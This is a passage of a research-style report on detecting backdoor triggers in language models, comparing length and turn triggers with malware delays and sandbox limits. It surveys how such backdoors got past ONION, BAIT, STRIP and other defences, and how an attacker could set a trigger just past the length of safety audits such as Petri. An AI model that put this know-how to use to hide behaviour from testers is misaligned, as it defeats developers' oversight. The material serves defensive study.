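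The difficulty is path explosion, which is worse in networks than in programs. A network with only 300 such neurons has up to $2^{300}$ patterns. Most of a program's branches ignore most of its input, but almost any change to a network's input may switch some neuron. Two stories of the same length on the same topic will therefore probably follow different "paths", so a new path is not a sign of new behaviour.

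Sun and colleagues therefore aimed to cover single neurons or pairs of them. Their tool, DeepConcolic, covered 97.60 percent of the neurons in a small network that reads handwritten digits. DeepXplore covered 81 to 83 percent, but it finished in seconds, while DeepConcolic had a limit of 12 hours. With the same settings, 13.93 percent of DeepConcolic's tests on the digit network exposed an error. On a network that classifies small photographs, it covered 84.98 percent of the neurons, but only 0.79 percent of its tests exposed an error. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that the method is limited by a "relatively shallow representation" of what networks do.

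Most current language models use smooth functions in place of ReLU, which removes even these comparisons, but attention can still contain branches. In *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewrote small Transformers as plain Python code and found that most of the branches came from one step in attention. Before turning a row of scores into weights, the code subtracts the largest score from all of them to keep the numbers manageable. Finding the largest score takes a series of comparisons, and the tool can use the solver to search for an input that makes a different score the largest.

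The code subtracts the largest score as a numerical precaution. In exact arithmetic, subtracting any other score would give the same weights, so taking the other side of one of these branches changes nothing by itself. Exploring the branches is still useful because an input that makes a different score the largest also shifts the model's attention, which may change the answer. The solver could not handle the exponentials in the next step, so the tool replaced them with ordinary numbers and then ran every candidate input on the original model to check it.

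The researchers let the tool change one value of an image and gave it 15 minutes per attempt. Across three Transformers and two networks of an older type, it changed the predicted label for 300 of 500 combinations of model and image. A search that used only the models' outputs did so for 75. On the researchers' main Transformer, random values in the same place succeeded only 1 to 5 percent of the time, so the solver contributed to the tool's success.

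The largest of those Transformers had 396,769 weights. Gemma-3-4B has about 10,000 times as many, and the researchers leave larger models to future work. Size may not be the main obstacle for length triggers. The solver looks for new values to put into an input of fixed size. A tester would want to solve for the number of tokens, but the formula has no variable for length, and changing the length changes the number of equations.

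### Which of the five requirements carry over

Of the five things that path exploration needs, a language model most clearly lacks a visible branch. Researchers have found substitutes in neuron activations and comparisons inside attention, but these divide up the inputs in ways that have no known connection with a trigger condition. Language models also lack a solvable condition, at least at the sizes people use. Losing the solver matters less for a length trigger than it would for NetSky, because length is a single whole number and a tester can try different values, as PFUZZER does with the values a computer returns.

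The tester still has to name a trigger source, and length is a convenient one because the tester can set it by supplying a longer text, without intercepting a clock. But length is harder to trace through the calculation. The system from Moser and colleagues could label data from the clock and identify the few branches that depended on it. In a Transformer, position affects attention from the first layer onward, so practically every later value would carry the label.

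A tester can rewind a language model without a snapshot by running the same text again with one thing changed. The spacing experiment did this, which is roughly what an analyst does by giving malware a false date. Rewinding becomes a problem again only when an agent uses tools, because the tester can't undo actions such as sending an email.

Whether a tester can recognise the payload depends on what the payload is. DeepXplore avoids this problem by comparing the outputs of several networks, which works when each output is a single label or a steering angle. Two language models seldom word a reply the same way, so a difference between their replies is weak evidence of a backdoor. Two models trained on the same poisoned data might well agree even when both produce the payload.

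Path exploration also kept a list of untried paths. When the malware system ran out of time, the analyst could see from the unused snapshots that the search was incomplete and where to resume it. A tester who has tried every input length up to 2,000 tokens on a language model has no such list, and nobody has yet found anything in a model's weights that would identify 2,001 as the next length to try.

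## How hard a trigger is to find by search

A tester who cannot find the trigger condition in a model's weights has to try different inputs and watch what the model does. The work depends on how many values the trigger source can take and on how reliably the payload appears at the right one:

$$\text{runs needed} = \text{values to try} \times \text{trials at each value}$$

### Counting the values

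If a model accepts up to 128,000 tokens, a tester can set off any threshold trigger with a single length, because an input that fills the window meets every possible threshold. A trigger set to one exact length could require testing all 128,000 lengths. A trigger that fires anywhere within a band of 1,000 tokens requires at most 128, because lengths spaced 1,000 tokens apart always include one inside the band.

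| Trigger condition | Values to try, at most |
|---|---|
| Length threshold | 1 |
| Length band of 1,000 tokens | 128 |
| Exact length | 128,000 |
| One minute of the year | 525,600 |
| Eight-letter word | about 209 billion |

The last figure, $26^8$, counts every string of eight letters. If the attacker chose a real English word, a dictionary would cut the list to some tens of thousands, which is fewer than the number of possible lengths. A trigger set to a turn number takes very few runs to find, because one conversation of 50 exchanges tests each of the first 50 turns.

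Long prompts take more compute to test than short ones, which reduces the advantage of searching for a length trigger over searching for a word trigger. Trying every length from 1 to 128,000 once means processing about 8.2 billion tokens. Trying every eight-letter string in a 20-token prompt means processing about 4.2 trillion. There are 1.6 million times as many strings as lengths, but searching them takes only about 500 times as many tokens. Lu and colleagues similarly note that, for turn triggers, longer conversations take more resources to run and inspect, so a tester with fixed resources can run fewer of them and cover less variety.

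The number of trials matters because a payload may not appear every time its condition holds. If it appears with probability $p$, and the trials are independent, the chance that $k$ trials all miss it is

$$(1 - p)^k$$

In one experiment by Wen and colleagues, a backdoored model leaked the conversation in 75 percent of chats longer than 700 tokens. At that rate, a tester who ran three trials would miss the payload about 1.6 percent of the time. In the system-prompt test, the rate was 15 percent at four tokens below the threshold, and a tester who ran three trials there would miss the payload 61 percent of the time. Each trial also has to use a different text, because repeating a text may only repeat the reply.

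All these counts assume that only the planted value works, which is often false for words. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and tested random selections of its tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token set off the payload about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. An 8-billion-weight Llama model often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less easily triggered by partial selections. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger drew harmful replies from backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

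A search for an unknown word may therefore end long before the 209-billionth try. Nobody can predict how much sooner, because the effect varied between models without a clear pattern. A search for an exact length also takes fewer tries, though the reduction is smaller, because the boundary is gradual and neighbouring lengths sometimes set off the payload.

### Three defences that were not looking at length

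By these counts a length threshold is about the easiest trigger to find, yet it got past all three published defences that Wen and colleagues tried, in at least some conditions.

The first, ONION, deletes words that look out of place, assuming that a planted trigger such as "cf" will be among them. The inputs were ordinary text, so there was no odd word to find. Before filtering, they averaged 100 tokens and the attack always succeeded. The most aggressive setting shortened them to 89.9 tokens on average, and the attack still succeeded 90.5 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues attribute the small drop to the shortening, which took some inputs below the length threshold.

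If that threshold was 90 tokens, as in the tests of the other two defences, roughly half of the filtered inputs should have been too short to trigger the backdoor. Most of those must still have produced the payload. Some may have done so because the boundary is gradual, and others because the model would have given those stories the attacker's label anyway.

BAIT looks for a suspicious output instead of a trigger. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, poisoning creates strong links between the successive tokens of a payload, and BAIT uses these links to reconstruct the payload without knowing the trigger. On models with a 90-token threshold, BAIT either stopped without a meaningful result or produced an unrelated string. It did not flag the clean models either.

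The length trigger may not be the only reason for this failure. If these were the news-sorting models, their payload was the single word "World", which gives BAIT no chain of tokens to follow. A test on the models that leak their system prompt would be more informative, because their payload begins with a fixed sentence. In a comparison by Bullwinkel and colleagues, BAIT detected backdoors with ordinary triggers in about 92 percent of the backdoored Phi-4-mini models and 77 percent of the Llama ones.

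The third defence, STRIP, mixes an input with random clean texts and checks whether the model's answer changes. Ordinary answers should vary with the added text, while a triggered model should keep giving the attacker's answer. STRIP measures the variation as entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each possible first token of the reply. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain of one token and rises as the probability spreads over more of them. Wen and colleagues made 15 altered copies of each input, and each added text was about 60 tokens long.

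| Original length | Approximate length with added text | Entropy, clean model | Entropy, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 85–94 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 35–44 | 95–104 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 45–54 | 105–114 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 55–64 | 115–124 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 65–70 | 125–130 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

STRIP could not distinguish the two models on the shortest inputs. On the longest, the backdoored model showed almost no variation, because the added text had pushed the copies past 90 tokens and accidentally set off the backdoor. The signal in the second row is weaker than expected, since copies of 95 tokens or more should nearly all have met the condition. The added texts probably varied in length, leaving some copies too short to trigger the backdoor.

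This success depends on where the threshold is. Sixty extra tokens would not help with a threshold of 50,000 tokens, and if the trigger is a range of lengths or one exact length, they could make the input too long to activate it.

Despite these failures, Wen and colleagues think that testers who vary the length could find the backdoor. Their measurements support this, because the jump in behaviour is obvious in every experiment that varied the length. But they knew the payload and roughly where to look, and they did not give unknown models to testers who knew neither.

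### Defences against turn triggers

Lu and colleagues tested seven defences on their turn-triggered models. Without a defence, the models produced the payload 96 to 99 percent of the time from the ninth turn onward.

| Defence | What it changes | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| ONION | Deletes odd words | 95.5–99.8% |
| Back-translation | Rewords the user's messages | 94.8–99.6% |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further | 70.6–97.0% |
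| Pruning (Llama-2 only) | Removes some weights | 52.4% |
| Quantization | Rounds the weights | 87.2–98.6% |
| Generic speaker labels | Replaces the names in the chat markers | 86.2–99.95% |
| Foreign chat format | Rewrites 60% of the chats in another format | 39.1–46.3% |

Some success rates were slightly higher with a defence than without one, so differences of a point or two mean little. The two defences that edit the user's words had practically no effect, as expected for a trigger that does not depend on those words. Fine-tuning had a substantial effect only on Mistral. Pruning roughly halved the success rate on Llama-2, but the model's MMLU score fell from 0.461 to 0.350.

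The foreign format worked better than the last row suggests. It applied to 60 percent of the chats, and in those the attack succeeded 4.6 percent of the time. Nearly all the attacks that still succeeded were in the 40 percent that kept the usual format. When the researchers changed the format of every chat, the success rate fell below 5 percent, but the models also lost much of their ability. MMLU scores dropped by 45.9 percent for the backdoored models and by 47.4 percent for clean ones, which makes the method impractical as a routine protection.

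The experiment supports the account of how the trigger works. Replacing only the speaker labels left enough structure for the models to keep count, but changing the labels, separators and message boundaries together did not.

All seven defences are meant to block or remove a backdoor, not to find one, so their failure is weak evidence of how hard a turn trigger is to find. One nine-exchange conversation with any of the four models would have revealed the fixed joke nearly every time. The version that shortens its answers would take more effort to find, because the tester would have to notice that the replies had become worse and rule out ordinary causes.

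### Newer detectors

Two detectors from 2026 assume no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. Neither has a published test on a length trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that collects strings recurring in the training examples a model leaks. It places short pieces of these strings before ordinary questions and ranks the pieces by three signs of a trigger: the model processes the piece almost separately from the question, its next tokens become more predictable, and its reply differs from the usual one. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten highest-ranked pieces changes the model's behaviour.

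The method detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. In the five fixed-sentence models it missed, the trigger either did not appear among the recurring strings or did not rank in the top ten. The paper's claims mainly cover triggers that are fixed pieces of text.

With a length trigger, there would be no such text to collect. The scanner also tries only pieces of two, five or ten tokens, placed before simple questions, so its inputs would stay far below any threshold an attacker would likely choose. The leak might still work, since it doesn't require the trigger to be a phrase.

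*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes the other detector, which does not need leaked examples. The researchers start with a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal values match those of the suspect model. The clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor, because the prompts contain no trigger. The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for those on which the internal values differ most.

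In tests of this method on eight backdoored models, prompts containing the trigger stood out from ordinary prompts in every model, by between 7 and 205 standard deviations. More usefully, prompts close to the trigger also stood out. One model's backdoor was triggered by users who were obsessed with Harry Potter, and ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6 standard deviations above the norm. A tester who had never thought of that trigger could identify its subject from the highest-scoring prompts.

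This depends on the trigger having a meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that an arbitrary string has no neighbours in meaning, so a tester who lacks the exact string gets little help. Length does have neighbours, since 89 tokens is close to 90, but the 518 groups of test prompts covered different subjects and kinds of request and were not arranged by length.

The method fails if the ordinary prompts already set off the backdoor, because the clean model then learns to imitate the backdoored behavior too. A collection with many long conversations might teach it a length trigger. A collection of short prompts would avoid this problem, but the two models might then differ on long inputs because the clean model was never trained to match the other on them. An experiment could show how much this matters. All the models tested so far have had 7 to 9 billion weights, and the researchers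 warn that finding no backdoor does not prove that none exists.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried the idea behind the Microsoft scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. They tested only one backdoor, but the result suggests that the leak is less dependable for triggers based on meaning than for fixed strings.

Qin, Hua and colleagues study an easier case, in which the tester already knows the payload and wants to find what triggers it, such as a prompt from which the model learns that the year is 2028. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes how to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. If the trigger were the length of the input, the model would have to state a property that no word in the input expresses.

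### Conditions joined together

An attacker can require two conditions at once, and the effect on the search depends on which two. An exact length joined to an unknown eight-letter word gives

$$128{,}000 \times 26^8 \approx 2.7 \times 10^{16}$$

combinations. A threshold joined to the same word gives no more combinations than the word alone, because the tester can leave the input at full length and vary only the word. Each try then takes 128,000 tokens instead of 20, however, so the search becomes 6,400 times as expensive. The practical risk is that testers divide the work. Someone who tries many words in short prompts will miss the trigger, and so will someone who tries ordinary texts of many lengths.

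Both studies built such a trigger from the string "cf". In the final version by Wen and colleagues, "cf" had almost no effect below the length threshold and reliably set off the payload above it. Lu and colleagues tested a combined trigger that required "cf" in the user's message and a conversation that had reached the ninth turn. It succeeded 95.6 to 98.7 percent of the time across the four models, and at least 99.98 percent of the other replies were free of the payload. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, points out that requiring several triggers together makes accidental activation much rarer. Users are therefore less likely to discover the backdoor by chance.

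Joining conditions also makes the attacker's job harder. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) tested triggers that required between one and ten strings to appear together, and found that the model needed more examples to learn conditions with more strings. A defender with correctly labelled examples needed about as many as the attacker to reconstruct the condition.

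Kaneko then made the defender find examples with an existing tool that searches for triggers. With one or two strings, this made no difference. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. These strings were all text, so the figures do not carry over directly to a trigger that combines a word with a length. They suggest that the extra difficulty comes mostly from finding inputs that set off the backdoor.

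The detector that compares internal values gave a similar result. One of the eight test models reacted only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a view on policy. The detector still found it, but with the weakest signal of the eight.

### What no tool can promise

One limit that better tools can't remove is the halting problem, which rules out a tool that finds every trigger in every program. Suppose a program runs a calculation and deletes the user's files if the calculation ever finishes. A tool that could always tell whether such a program deletes files could also tell whether any given calculation finishes, which is impossible. Brumley and colleagues don't see this as a reason to give up, because a condition too hard for MineSweeper's solver is likely to be even harder for a person.

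The theorem does not apply to a language model's weights in the same way. A model with a fixed window and a fixed vocabulary has a finite number of possible inputs, and the calculation for each next token always ends. In principle, a tester could try them all. With 32,000 tokens to choose from and 128,000 places to fill, there are

$$32{,}000^{128{,}000}$$

inputs of full length alone, a number with more than 576,000 digits. The search is possible on paper and hopeless in practice. An agent that can write and run programs brings the original theorem back, because its behaviour can depend on whether one of those programs finishes.

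Cryptography sets a second limit. *Impeding Malware Analysis Using Conditional Code Obfuscation* (Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues, 2008) showed that malware can hide its condition behind a one-way function, which is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, so a solver cannot work back to the trigger value. The analyst can still guess values, and in slides on the work, Sharif gives the time this takes as the number of possible values multiplied by the time to test each, with $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible values for a 32-bit integer.

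*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result for models. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it tell any customer how to change a few digits of an application so that the model approves it. The bank cannot detect this backdoor, however much it tests the model.

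They prove this in two forms, under different assumptions. In the first, the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. If secure digital signatures exist, no efficient method can find even one application on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This holds for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories).

In the second form, the bank also sees the weights and the training data, and still no efficient method can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for certain simple kinds of model, in which training starts from random features, and not for Transformers. The proof requires the attacker to control that randomness, and it assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, including some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). According to Kaneko, Draguns and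 colleagues later built cryptographic conditions into Transformers by writing them directly into the weights.

### Why length is a poor secret

Length alone cannot give an attacker this kind of protection. A cryptographic key works because nobody can try all its values. A typical 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, while a window of 128,000 tokens allows at most 128,000 lengths, and a window of a million tokens allows at most a million. Hiding the condition better inside the weights would not help, because a tester can run the model at each length without reading the weights.

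The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues also requires triggering inputs to be vanishingly rare in ordinary use. If they were common, the bank would find them by testing the model on real loan applications. Users would often cross a length threshold in long conversations. An exact length would come up less often, but at a rate of one input in 128,000, a busy chatbot would still hit it every day.

The way the backdoor gets into the model imposes another limit. Kaneko considers attackers who can influence training only through the answers attached to poisoned examples. The model has to learn the trigger condition from those examples, so a defender who has equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. Let $V$ be the attacker's condition and $h$ the defender's reconstruction. If the backdoor fails on a share $\varepsilon_1$ of the inputs that should set it off, and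 goes off on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of those that should not, then

$$\Pr[h(x) \ne V(x)] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$$

The defender's version is therefore at least as accurate as the worse of the attacker's two results. This means the attacker cannot plant a condition using this method if it is too complicated for the defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four models with lists of 16 numbers. When the condition depended on the number in one secret position, the backdoored models applied it with 86 to 94 percent accuracy and the defenders reconstructed it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. When it depended on a secret weighting of all 16 numbers, neither the models nor the defenders did better than chance. The backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

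The proof assumes that the defender can examine the weights, and that the training examples come from the same mix of inputs on which the attacker wants the backdoor to work. The news-sorting backdoor seems to fit, since the attacker mislabels texts of a certain length, although Kaneko did not test length. The assumption most generous to the defender is that they already have labelled examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. Kaneko acknowledges that getting these examples is a separate problem. It is a small problem for a length threshold, because any sufficiently long text will do, but for a secret phrase most of the work is finding the first example.

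## Triggers set beyond the end of the test

A tester can reach any length threshold with one long enough input, but must run that input. Testers have other things to try, so malware analysts stop each test after a certain time, and people who test language models stop after a certain number of turns or tokens. An attacker who knows roughly where tests stop can set the trigger past that point without hiding it in any other way.

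### How long sandboxes run a program

Security companies rarely say how long they run each suspect program. *Does Every Second Count?* (Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues, 2021) measured this with a harmless program that contacted the researchers' server every ten seconds. The researchers submitted it to several online sandboxes and to VirusTotal, which passes files on to many security companies. Within a month, 32 sandboxes had run it. Twenty-three ran it once, for between 30 seconds and four minutes. Five ran it several times, for two or three minutes each time. The other four shortened the program's pauses and stopped within three minutes.

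Academic researchers make similar choices. Two minutes was the most common time limit in the papers that Küchler and colleagues reviewed, and none of those papers supported its choice with an experiment. The 100 seconds that Moser and colleagues allowed for each sample was within the usual range.

Companies that test software for malware have good reason to stop each test early, since they may process hundreds of thousands of samples a day. One extra minute for each of 300,000 daily samples would occupy about 208 more machines around the clock. Malware authors take advantage of this by delaying their programs. MITRE ATT&CK's *Delay Execution*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists pauses, scheduled tasks and needless loops among the ways to do this, and notes that such loops can outlast automated analysis.

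### Stalling code

The simplest way for a program to wait is to request a pause from the operating system, which a sandbox can skip. *The Power of Procrastination* (Kolbitsch, Kirda and Kruegel, 2011) describes stalling code, which is harder to counter. This code keeps the processor busy with pointless work that takes much longer in a sandbox than on an ordinary computer.

One of their examples, a Trojan from 2010, runs a loop 15 million times. Each time, it requests the computer's uptime from Windows twice and ignores the result. The loop takes milliseconds on an ordinary computer. The researchers' sandbox, Anubis, logged a record before and after every request, 60 million in total, and they estimated that the loop would take about ten hours there.

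The difference in speed matters to malware authors because a long delay is also risky on a victim's computer, where antivirus software, an attentive user or a restart might stop the program before it does anything. Stalling code delays the payload on the analyst's computer but lets it run almost immediately on the victim's.

Path exploration does not help against stalling code, because the code does not check its environment. Stalling code is barely a logic bomb, since its only test is whether a loop has finished, and the payload will run on every machine that finishes the loop.

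Kolbitsch and colleagues built a system called Hasten to get past such loops. Every five seconds, it checks the program's requests to the operating system for signs that the program has stopped making progress. If it finds any, it looks for the loop responsible and stops recording that code in detail. If the program still runs too slowly, Hasten forces it out of the loop.

A forced exit leaves the loop's counter at the wrong value, and malware can check for this. Hasten therefore marks every value that the loop would have changed. If the program later tests one of them, Hasten works out the correct value by running only the necessary instructions, at full speed, on an ordinary machine.

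The researchers tested Hasten on 29,102 samples submitted to Anubis between August 2010 and February 2011, all of which were still running when the usual limit of 240 seconds expired. Hasten detected too little progress in 9,826 of them and found a loop in 6,237. It revealed new activity, such as writing files or contacting a server, in 1,552 samples, about 5 percent of the total, or in 3,275 by a more generous count. To avoid mistaking random variation for an effect of Hasten, the researchers also ran each sample without it at the same time.

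Only some of these loops were deliberate obstacles, most clearly those in 543 samples that called one of two functions more than 5,000 times for no apparent purpose. These samples were just under 2 percent of those tested, and the share among all malware would be lower because the test left out every program that finished within four minutes.

### What happens after the first minutes

Küchler and colleagues also measured how much an analyst misses by stopping early. Over six months in 2019 and 2020, they ran 100,000 fresh Windows programs, about 86,000 of them malicious, for up to 15 minutes each. Their system skipped pauses but recorded each one's intended length, so they could add the pauses back into the timeline.

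Most programs either finished within two minutes or were still running after ten. About 98 percent of the code that ran during the 15 minutes had already run in the first two. The programs kept making requests to the operating system after the first two minutes, but mostly from code that had run before.

The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish malicious programs from harmless ones, using only programs that ran for at least five minutes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, it scored 0.968 with data from the first minute and 0.966 with data from the first ten minutes. The researchers recommend running each program for two minutes for most purposes, adjusted for how much the sandbox slows it down.

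This is good advice for sorting large numbers of samples, but weak evidence that malware rarely delays its payload. The 98 percent is a share of the code that ran within 15 minutes, so it excludes any payload due after an hour. A typical run reached only 10 to 40 percent of a program's code. The researchers also discarded about a tenth of the samples for doing too little, and some of those may have been waiting.

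The right time limit also depends on what the analyst wants to know. Küchler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Rossow and colleagues ran malware for an hour. In the first five minutes, they saw 95 percent of the network protocols the malware used, but only 23.6 percent of the addresses it contacted.

### Changing the clock

If malware is triggered by a date, an analyst can change the computer's clock instead of waiting. Setting the date to 6 March would have triggered Michelangelo at any time of year. *Temporal Search* (Crandall, Wassermann and colleagues, 2006) explains why this does not always work.

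One example is the Kama Sutra worm, which deletes files on the third day of every month. It checks the date only once, 30 minutes after it infects the computer or the computer restarts. Suppose an analyst infects a machine on 1 January and speeds up its clock so that a year passes in an hour. The worm checks the date after about a fifth of a second of real time, when it is still 1 January, and doesn't check again. The third of the month then passes twelve times without the worm deleting anything.

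A very fast clock causes other problems. A worm may run hundreds of tasks at once, and on an overloaded machine the important one may not run during the few moments that represent the right day. Malware can also easily detect such a large change in speed.

Crandall and colleagues therefore changed the speed by only 10 to 35 percent. To find the computer's timers, they looked for places in memory that the system updated faster or slower to match. They then traced the timers' values through the system to the comparisons that depended on them, much as MineSweeper did a year later.

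They tried this on six worms and found conditions on the day of the month in four. For Code Red, they found comparisons with 20 and 28, the days its attack on the White House's internet address begins and ends. The tool could not recover conditions on the month or year, because Windows calculates these in loops the tool could not follow. It found nothing useful for Kama Sutra or another worm, Sober.X.

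Sober.X gets the time from a list of 40 internet servers instead of the computer's own clock, so an analyst who wants to change the date has to fake the servers' replies. Changing the clock would not affect the Trojan with 15 million rounds either, because it counts its own rounds instead of using the time. Crandall and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who knows their method can evade it.

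### Conversations that set off their own trigger

A length trigger depends on the amount of text rather than on time, and ordinary users supply that text. Wen and colleagues tested this with a backdoored model that could use tools. They simulated a harmless user who chatted with the model over several turns and never typed a trigger. Once the conversation was long enough, the model was supposed to include in its reply a command that would email the conversation to the attacker.

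| Conversation length in tokens | Trials | Wrote the email command | Put the conversation in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 500–700 | 46 | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Over 700 | 32 | 78.1% | 75.0% |

The 75 percent is 24 conversations out of 32. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 58 to 87 percent. A leak counted as correct if its first 30 tokens matched the real conversation, so the table does not show how often the model copied the whole conversation.

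Wen and colleagues counted a trial if the model wrote the command, whether or not the surrounding software sent the email. They call the experiment a proof of concept and say that its practical effect would depend on the model, the tools and the rules for approving actions. If a product asks the user to confirm every email, the user has a chance to notice. In a product without tools, the model could still repeat private material in its reply, but the attacker would need a way to see that reply.

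At 250 tokens per exchange, a conversation passes 700 tokens in its third exchange, so the experiment shows that normal use can set off a length trigger. Even a brief test conversation would reach that length, though, so the experiment does not show that such a trigger can stay inactive until testing ends.

### The cost of testing long conversations

Lu and colleagues argue that attackers can hide a turn trigger by placing it deeper than testers usually go, since longer conversations use up a testing budget faster. They did not measure this cost, but a rough calculation shows how fast it can grow. Suppose each exchange adds $s$ tokens and the software sends the whole conversation to the model every time. Over $n$ exchanges, the model processes

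$$s + 2s + \dots + ns = \frac{s\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. With 250 tokens per exchange, that is 13,750 tokens for ten exchanges and 116,250 for thirty. A conversation three times as long costs more than eight times as much, so a budget for 100 short conversations would pay for about 12 long ones. Software that stores its calculations for the earlier text can avoid much of the repetition. The cost is then closer to proportional, and the same budget would pay for about 33.

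If a program in a sandbox waits ten minutes and the analyst cannot skip the wait, the run takes ten minutes, however much computing power is available. Küchler and colleagues needed about an hour per program for their full analysis. The total was more than 4,100 days of computing time, which they spread over 80 virtual machines.

A tester can supply 50,000 tokens in a single request instead of waiting for a conversation to grow, though processing them takes computation. The closest equivalent to moving the clock is an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who spread out the position numbers of short texts. A tester who can supply a longer text has less need of this method.

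This shortcut can fail much as the fast clock did with Kama Sutra. A single 50,000-token document takes up only one turn, so a model with a trigger at the ninth turn would answer normally. To reach that trigger, the input must also contain the earlier turns, with their markers. Those turns need not come from one long live chat, since joining shorter conversations together worked for Lu and colleagues. A person or another model still has to judge the replies.

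### How long current safety tests are

Developers now use automated audits to test how models behave in conversation. In Petri, a widely available audit tool, one model invents a situation and plays the user, the target model responds, and a third model judges the transcript. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic created Petri and has used it in alignment assessments of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has now handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

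By default, Petri stops each scenario after 30 auditor turns. Its documentation, Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, lists this limit as one of the two main settings that control cost, along with how the tool shortens the auditor's context in long audits. The full default audit has more than 170 scenarios and usually takes a few hours, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

Users can choose another limit. Two Safety Research tutorials for an earlier version of the tool use different ones. *Running Petri Eval* sets the limit at 40 turns, and *First audit*, which introduces the tool with a short run, sets it at 12. The auditor can also rewind a conversation and try a different approach, so any one conversation may have fewer turns than the auditor took in total.

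Anthropic's own audits are larger. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the company's method, reports 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. Anthropic also reports results from an automated behavioural audit of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. More sessions can cover more situations, but the chance that a length trigger is set beyond the end of the test depends on how long the sessions are.

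A default Petri audit could easily run long enough to trigger the backdoors in the published experiments, which needed nine turns or about 700 tokens. But an attacker could set a trigger anywhere in the context window, and the audit would cover only a small part of it. Thirty exchanges of 250 tokens come to 7,500 tokens, about 6 percent of a 128,000-token window. Audits of agents can cover much more, because a single file or search result may add thousands of tokens.

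### Where an attacker would put the threshold

These limits suggest that if attackers plant length or turn thresholds for unsuspecting users to cross, they will tend to set them just past the usual length of tests. Testers could discover a lower threshold before release. A much higher one is less likely to be discovered, but most users would never reach it because few conversations get that long.

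Stalling code avoids this trade-off by running slowly for the analyst and quickly for the victim. A length trigger cannot do the same, because a threshold of 10,000 tokens is equally long for both. An attacker who raises the threshold to hide the trigger better therefore loses some victims, which is the main reason to expect thresholds *just* past the length of the tests and not far beyond it.

Malware offers better evidence that attackers wait past the end of a test than that they wait only slightly past it. The sabotaged industrial package Sharp7Extend waits 30 to 90 minutes, far longer than the four minutes that the longest-running sandboxes allowed. In the 15-minute study by Küchler and colleagues, 3.1 percent of the malicious samples paused for more than three minutes in total and 2.3 percent for more than ten. So about three quarters of the samples that paused for more than three minutes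 paused for more than ten, well past the usual limits.

However, those totals are a poor guide to how long malware authors meant to delay a payload. Among malicious samples that paused at all, the average total was about 33 days. Some programs must have requested enormous pauses, or repeated a loop far more often than they normally would because the sandbox skipped each pause.

The prediction also assumes that attackers know how long the tests are. Petri's default test length is public, and malware authors could measure sandbox limits with a probe like the one Küchler and colleagues used. But someone who poisons training data must choose the threshold before the developer tests the finished model, and cannot adjust it if the developer switches from 30 turns to 100. A cautious attacker might leave a wide margin, which would make the pattern harder to see.

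To confirm the prediction, investigators would need to find several poisoned models outside the laboratory with thresholds slightly above the test limits that were common when the attackers prepared the data. The evidence would be stronger if later attackers chose higher thresholds after tests became longer. The published experiments can neither support nor weaken the prediction, because the researchers chose their thresholds of 64 tokens, 90 tokens and nine turns for their own purposes.

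Thresholds of a few hundred tokens in real attacks would count against the prediction, because they would suggest that the attackers weren't worried about tests of even moderate length. Thresholds near the maximum context would also count against it if the attackers were relying on ordinary users to trigger the backdoor. An attacker who plans to trigger it personally can supply a very long input, so has no reason to keep the threshold low.

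## Planted triggers and ordinary changes with length in deployed models

A tester who gives a model much longer inputs than usual will probably see its behaviour change, whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor. Ordinary models make more mistakes on long inputs, and some refuse more or fewer requests. Malware analysts face the same difficulty, because harmless programs also behave differently under certain conditions.

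### Narrow conditions in harmless apps

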